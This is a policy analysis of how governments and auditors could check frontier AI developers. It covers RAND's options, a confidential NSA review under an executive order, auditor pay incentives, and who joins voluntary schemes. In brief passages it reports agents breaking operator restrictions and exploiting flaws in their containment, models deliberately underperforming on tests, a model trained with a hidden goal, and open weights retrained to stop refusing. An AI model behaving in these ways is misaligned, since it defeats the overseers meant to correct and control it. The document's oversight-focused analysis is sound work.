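In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence suppliers, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed research and company policies, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI labs at the time.

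The cases show in detail what happens when a regime is weak in leadership and capacity, requirements, verification or enforcement, but they cannot show which regime protects best.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for US government agencies, was too slow to keep up as more providers applied. Some agencies stopped waiting and used unapproved services, which the programme exists to prevent.

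Health privacy enforcement was short of staff. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces security rules for more than a million care providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff fell by 30%, to only 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. With 60 investigators, each would have had more than 16,000 organisations to watch. In 2024 its inspector general also found that the department's audits were too narrow to show whether organisations were protecting electronic records.

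In its early years the department mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had a similar problem with suppliers that assessed their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found suppliers that did not require a second proof of identity at login or did not properly manage known software flaws. Many suppliers now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

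Payment card companies did have outside checks, but the approved scanning tools missed known flaws. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao, cited by Mitch and colleagues, built a mock online shop with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines. They then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool, and 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified the site.

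An AI scheme could copy the mock shop by planting known faults and counting how many its testers find. This would let the operator measure p instead of guessing it.

A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants considered it irrelevant to them. The department's legal authority to run the programme expired in 2023, so it can no longer enforce the outdated rules. Before 2005, the electricity industry's voluntary body had current standards but no power to enforce them.

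Some of these failures matter less for AI. A dozen frontier developers need far fewer inspectors than a million health care organisations, and an operator could get to know each company well. But tests that miss flaws and guidance that goes out of date are probably bigger problems for AI, because the technology is newer and changes faster.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design four ways of getting AI developers to protect their systems from theft, misuse and tampering.

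| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law lets an agency inspect developers, test their defences and fine them | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to supply agencies pass an outside assessment run through FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
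| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own practices, and agencies offer intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The government option shows how much capacity a high rating requires. An expanded CAISI would review each leading developer's security plan, interview its staff, and receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Government hackers would attack the developer's systems to test them. A developer that failed would first get a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical fault. After that, fines could start at $100,000 for moderate violations and reach $10 million plus $5 million a day for critical ones, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue.

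The ratings assume that each operator can do its job. Authorisation for federal use would depend on the same programme, and agencies have already worked around its backlog. A mandate without inspectors might achieve less than a well-run certificate. An advantage of the industry option is that developers know which precautions give the most protection for their cost. Its weakness is enforcement, because the consortium would have to publicise members' failures, which could put developers off joining.

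### The confidential review under Executive Order 14409

The US government set up its own voluntary scheme in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how good models had become at finding software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works as follows:

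1. The government tests a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

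The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval, so the government cannot use it to stop a release, even if a review goes badly. The process gives the government time to fix its own systems before a model that can attack them becomes widely available.

A May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing of that draft hours beforehand.

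Even a 30-day review period requires a fair number of people. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, and each review occupies one team for the full 30 days. The 30 reviews a year would take 900 team-days, so the government would need three teams if the submissions were evenly spaced. If all five developers submitted in the same month, it would need five. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would also require different specialists.

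#### What outsiders know about it

The administration had finished the detailed framework by early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still confidential on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

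It is therefore hard to know who takes part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Anthropic appears to have followed a related White House request about which governments see its models first, but that does not show that it submitted a model for this review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the framework, but that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

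There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to underperform and avoid the designation, and a published benchmark might reveal which attacks worry the government. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who may join, how long a review takes or what happens to the results. Keeping those rules secret also makes the reward smaller, because a review adds little to a developer's reputation if customers cannot confirm it.

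The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The order also gives no public criteria for trusted partners, although they get early access to the most capable models. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. However, an extra assessor would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

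Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to make the reviews compulsory. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The research centres would largely resolve his concern about clearances. A bill he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November would give the NSA 30 days for a review, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a shortage of reviewers would in effect make the review optional.

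### Three government testing bodies compared

CAISI tests models under separate agreements that predate the framework. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The three new agreements let CAISI test in classified settings, draw on experts from other agencies and receive models with reduced safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Testers learn more from a model without its usual refusals, because they can see what a criminal could do after getting past them.

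| Body | Resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | By agreement with five developers |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year | By agreement with developers |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140 staff planned at its launch in 2024, for all its work | By law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The British figure is estimated from the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, which puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The EU figure comes from a hiring plan that also covered lawyers, economists and administrators, so it overstates how many people can test a model.

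CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the government pushed out Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days in the job. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. A body that needs experts on frontier models will have to hire many of them from frontier developers, so excluding them would leave it short of expertise.

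Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could soften CAISI's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring more money. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening.

CAISI can still write guidance. In October it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines a near miss and a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's restrictions. Shared definitions help with verification, because the body running a scheme cannot compare developers' incident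 reports if each one decides for itself what an incident is. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them.

The British institute has much more money, but it too needs permission to test new models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations.

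The EU's AI Office does not need developers' permission to carry out checks, but it still needs people who know what information to ask for and how to use it.

More staff and better access would not make the tests themselves reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are often weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that accuracy falls as testers move from a single model to systems of several interacting agents, because more things can affect the result. A well-funded operator can still have a low p for the failures that matter most.

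### What an outside auditor would examine

Governments could leave much of the checking to private auditors, as the White House accord does and as Dean Ball's certification scheme would. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends that such auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor should check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

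Testing a model covers only part of what the body must check. A company whose product tests well can still store the model's weights carelessly, or run a more dangerous model internally that it never releases. Auditors should also look at computing hardware and at how the company makes decisions about safety. They would need access to the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. They would also see how the company divides its computing power, which outsiders could not see when OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a safety team.

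In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The mock online shop used the same method. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The test was small, with four teams and one model, but it suggests that an auditor restricted to the public product could miss a serious fault.

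Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How the company manages risk as a whole, with more confidential information and less reliance on its word | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
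| AAL-3 | The same with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The difference between the levels matters most when a developer intends to shirk. An AAL-1 audit can catch an honest mistake, but a company that controls most of the evidence can hide a problem it already knows about from the auditor. The White House accord does not specify a level, so a company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor for an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

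A correct audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the rest with automated tools.

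To protect commercial secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and prospective buyers already see confidential information on similar terms. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit from wider auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. It is less of a concern for their assessment of current audits, which is unflattering to the evaluators.

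### How to pay auditors so that they keep looking

When developers hire their own auditors, as under the White House accord, those auditors have the same reason to be lenient as Ball's certifiers do. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

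In *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) argue against having the government pay auditors a bounty for each violation they catch. They model a market in which private regulators check AI companies and the government sets the regulators' rewards. The regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour. Companies learn how closely their regulator is checking and adjust how safely they behave.

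An example with invented numbers shows why a bounty fails. Suppose an auditor earns a bounty of 50 for each violation it catches. Ordinary tests catch 40% of violations, and better tests catch 90% but cost an extra 10 per audit. If companies are all breaking the rules, the auditor earns an average of 20 per audit with ordinary tests and 35 with better ones (45 minus the extra 10), so it invests in better tests. The companies then notice that they will probably get caught and start to comply. With no violations to catch, the auditor loses 10 on every audit, so it goes back to ordinary tests, and the companies go back to breaking the rules. The auditor recovers the extra cost of better tests only if companies break the rules in at least 40% of audits.

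Bova and colleagues would instead pay auditors every time, except when the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught. The next table compares the auditor's average income once companies have adjusted to its tests, assuming the government discovers every missed violation. It includes a fixed fee, which is closer to what developers pay now.

| How the auditor is paid | Better tests (companies comply) | Ordinary tests (companies break the rules) | What the auditor chooses |
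|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 50 | 40 | 50 | Ordinary tests |
| Bounty of 50 per violation caught | −10 | 20 | Ordinary tests |
| Fee of 50, withheld after a missed violation | 40 | 20 | Better tests |

Companies adjust in the same way in all three rows, but the effect on the auditor differs. Good behaviour by the companies removes an auditor's income from bounties but protects its income from a fee that it can lose. With such a fee, an auditor that stops improving its tests soon has clients whose violations it will miss.

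The last row depends on somebody finding the misses. If the government discovers only some of them, ordinary tests become more profitable, and in this example the auditor invests only if the government discovers more than a third. Adding a fine of 50 for each discovered miss would lower that threshold to a sixth. The government could find misses by repeating a sample of audits, investigating incidents, protecting whistleblowers or planting faults. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies, which could do some of this work.

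Unlike a bounty, the scheme also costs money in years when every company complies, though with a dozen frontier developers the sums would be modest. The harder problem is deciding what an auditor should have caught. If no available test could have revealed a fault, withholding the fee would punish the auditor for the limits of those tests, and good auditors might leave the business. Whoever makes that decision needs to understand frontier models nearly as well as the auditors do, so a government that hires private auditors needs fewer experts of its own but still needs some.

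## Which developers join, and whose participation matters most

An auditor can examine only the developers that give it access, so a scheme's effect depends on which developers join as well as on how well it checks them. Older programmes provide some evidence of which companies join first and which of them then do the work that joining involves.

### The companies that joined 33/50

Under the EPA's 33/50 programme, companies pledged to cut their toxic releases. Researchers could compare companies that joined with those that did not, because both reported their releases to a public register. Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found that large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to join, and that participation was higher in industries with more consumer contact.

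*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, their earlier research summary in *Resources*, reports that the EPA invited 555 companies with substantial releases in February 1991 and later extended the invitation to the rest. By March 1994 it had invited more than 8,000 companies, and nearly 1,200 had joined. Participation reached 60% at one point among the first 555 but stayed below 15% among the roughly 6,000 later invitees in the study. In any industry, participants were a small minority of the invited firms but produced a large share of that industry's toxic emissions.

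The first group consisted of big polluters, which explains part of the gap between 60% and 15%. The EPA also consulted those companies extensively and had comparatively little contact with the others, which Arora and Cason consider a significant influence. The operator of an AI scheme could consult every frontier developer that extensively, since there are only about a dozen.

Companies that polluted heavily relative to their sales were sometimes less likely to join, because switching to other chemicals would cost them more per dollar of sales. A small developer with a very capable model is in a similar position. Its model may be nearly as dangerous as a leading developer's, but it has much less revenue to pay for testing and security.

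Public pressure seems to matter too. Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. A developer with a popular chatbot faces more of this pressure than one whose model reaches people through other companies' products.

### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a US programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from electricity generation. The industry helped create it to head off regulation. Each utility set its own commitment for 2000, reported on it every year, and could leave at any time without penalty.

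The study covered 132 investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two had helped negotiate the rules and joined at a public ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used each utility's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join early, late or not at all. They then tested whether those probabilities explained the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

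Early joiners had been under more pressure. Their states' members of Congress voted for environmental measures more often, and the utilities spent more on regulatory cases. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the four largest sellers in a state. They had already invested more in controlling air pollution, while late joiners had invested less than the utilities that never joined.

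Early joiners then cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole. The study puts the relative reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. Those sizes are doubtful, because in the study's own worked example an early joiner's emissions fall 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. The method also relies on the assumption that political pressure affects emissions only by getting utilities to join, but a utility under pressure might have cut its emissions without joining. The difference between early and late joiners is therefore more credible than the claim that joining caused it.

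Late joiners had reasons to do little. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally, so a new member could assume that nobody would miss its contribution. Meanwhile, staying out had become embarrassing. A campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined. Delmas and Keller found that late joiners in WasteWise, an EPA programme for reducing solid waste, also failed to follow through.

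These studies only partly support the common claim that large, visible companies join because they have the least left to change. The early joiners of Climate Challenge had a head start, but they also relied on fossil fuels more than the late joiners did, and the biggest participants in 33/50 had the most pollution to cut. The first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored higher than the second group, though nobody measured either group's starting point. An operator should probably welcome the leaders but be more suspicious of companies that join once membership has become fashionable, and withhold the reward from those later joiners until they pass a first check.

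### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code in summer 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Most of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, do not build frontier models.

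xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an "over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the law's requirements on copyright and transparency. For a scheme concerned with severe risks, xAI accepted the part that matters.

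Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that it created legal uncertainties and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has not signed, but in July 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports. By the end of that month, about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code, about half of them small and new companies, according to the European Commission (2026).

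Meta may have made different choices about the two codes because they imposed different burdens. It had been labelling AI-generated content since 2024, whereas the safety chapter would have required it to justify the release of its most capable models to a regulator. The reward does not obviously explain the difference, because both codes offer an easier way to show compliance with a binding law. Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, which requires much less than the EU's safety chapter.

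Other pledges in late 2026 attracted many of the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, in which they promise mechanisms for shutting models down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge can't be enforced effectively. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If the same companies keep signing, each new pledge covers few additional developers.

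Companies that signed the EU code have still faced questions from the European Commission. In October 2026 the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, and from several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright. These questions are reasonable after the year's break-ins, but they make signing less attractive to companies that hoped it would bring less scrutiny.

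### Chinese developers

No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and no major Chinese developer is on the current list. Some Chinese developers have made other safety commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. Those commitments included setting up safety teams and testing models with simulated attacks.

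There is little public evidence of follow-through by Chinese developers. None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR lists comes from a Chinese company, and the Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index got some of its lowest grades. Both sources depend heavily on what companies publish, so these companies may run tests they don't disclose. Chinese law requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, but the assessments have focused largely on content. Outsiders still cannot confirm whether Chinese developers check for the risks in the Seoul commitments.

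Most of the rewards in American proposals would not attract Chinese developers, who cannot use a US security clearance and are unlikely to win a Pentagon contract. Access to foreign customers is more promising, because a developer that wants to sell in Europe is subject to European law whether or not it signs the code. Arbel's proposed customer credit could also attract them, but only if they want American customers and agree to be assessed.

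### Models that anyone can download

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as do Mistral and some American companies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer and repair a faulty safeguard. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies.

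This weakens a scheme's usual penalties. An operator can revoke a certificate, but the model stays in circulation. The useful requirements are therefore those that apply before release:

- test the model with its refusals removed, as an attacker would use it
- leave especially dangerous material out of the training data
- withhold the weights if the model crosses a danger threshold.

The last is a lot to ask of a company whose business depends on publishing its models. But open weights make some checks easier, because any competent tester can examine the model without the developer's permission. Mistral signed the full EU code, which shows that an open-weight developer can at least agree to a demanding scheme.

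In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models in cybersecurity by only six to seven months.

The leaders' safeguards can keep a new capability away from criminals for roughly as long as the gap lasts. Half a year is enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, so the safeguards are worth having even if an open model later matches the leaders. But the gap may be shorter for other dangerous capabilities, and a single release could close it.

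### When one absent developer undoes the gain

How much harm a developer does by staying out of a scheme depends on the kind of risk. Suppose there are five developers who, without a scheme, would together cause ten serious incidents per century. The next table uses invented figures to show the expected number of incidents under different assumptions.

| Type of risk | No scheme | Four join | All five join |
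|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and the absent developer's model is as capable as the others | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Misuse, and the absent developer's model is much weaker | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Accidents, and all five developers are equally risky | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Accidents, and the absent developer causes six of the ten | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the first row, criminals switch to the unprotected model, so the other four developers' safeguards achieve nothing. In the second, the unprotected model is of little use to them, and the scheme gets most of the possible benefit without the fifth developer.

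Suppose four of five developers join a scheme that halves each member's accident rate. The scheme loses a fifth of its possible benefit if all five developers are equally risky, but three fifths if the one that stays out is the most dangerous and causes three fifths of all accidents.

A developer that stays out can also lead members to do less, because some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of the code that they could use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). If the office enforces this, one developer's careless release will be less likely to lead signatories to lower their standards.

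### A strict scheme for a few or a lenient one for many

Strict requirements deter some companies, so an operator often has to choose between stricter requirements and wider membership. Suppose five developers cause ten accidents in total. A strict scheme halves its members' accidents, but only the two leading developers join. A lenient scheme attracts all five but prevents only a tenth of their accidents. If each developer causes two accidents, the strict scheme reduces the total to eight and the lenient one to nine. If the two leaders cause four each, the strict scheme reduces the total to six, and the lenient one still reduces it only to nine.

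The lenient scheme does better against misuse when all five models are equally capable. It might make every model slightly harder to misuse, while the strict scheme does nothing to prevent misuse because criminals can use any of the three models outside it. A strict scheme is therefore better for preventing accidents at the leading companies, and for preventing misuse while only those companies have the dangerous capability. Open models are only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so its advantage against misuse does not last long.

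Leniency also reduces what a careful developer gains by joining, because it shares a reputation with weaker companies. That shared reputation is the main benefit of membership, according to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. Customers may also take the certificate to mean more than it does, and a developer that was doing more than the scheme requires could relax its practices and keep its certificate.

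### Tiered membership

An operator can avoid some of this conflict by offering several levels of membership. In the EU code's version of this, the safety chapter is meant for the few developers with the most capable models, but others may sign it and specify which of their models it will cover, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A smaller developer can therefore prepare for the stricter requirements before it has to meet them.

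A leading developer may settle for the lower tier. Suppose a basic tier offers a reward worth 80 and costs 20, while an advanced tier offers 150 and costs the leader 100. If checks are good enough to prevent shirking, the leader gains 60 from the basic tier and 50 from the advanced one, so it chooses the basic tier. Cutting the basic reward to 60 lowers the leader's gain from that tier to 40, so it chooses the advanced tier instead. A small developer that would have to spend 200 on the advanced measures still joins the basic tier.

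The operator could instead assign tiers by capability, so that the developer of a frontier model qualifies only for the advanced tier. This prevents leading developers from earning an easy reward in the basic tier, but those that find the advanced tier too expensive will not join. The operator would also have to test models before assigning tiers, because computing power and revenue do not reliably identify models that reach a dangerous capability on a small budget. A developer in the basic tier would have to move to the advanced tier when its next model crossed the capability threshold, and would have to do so before release if the model was open-weight.
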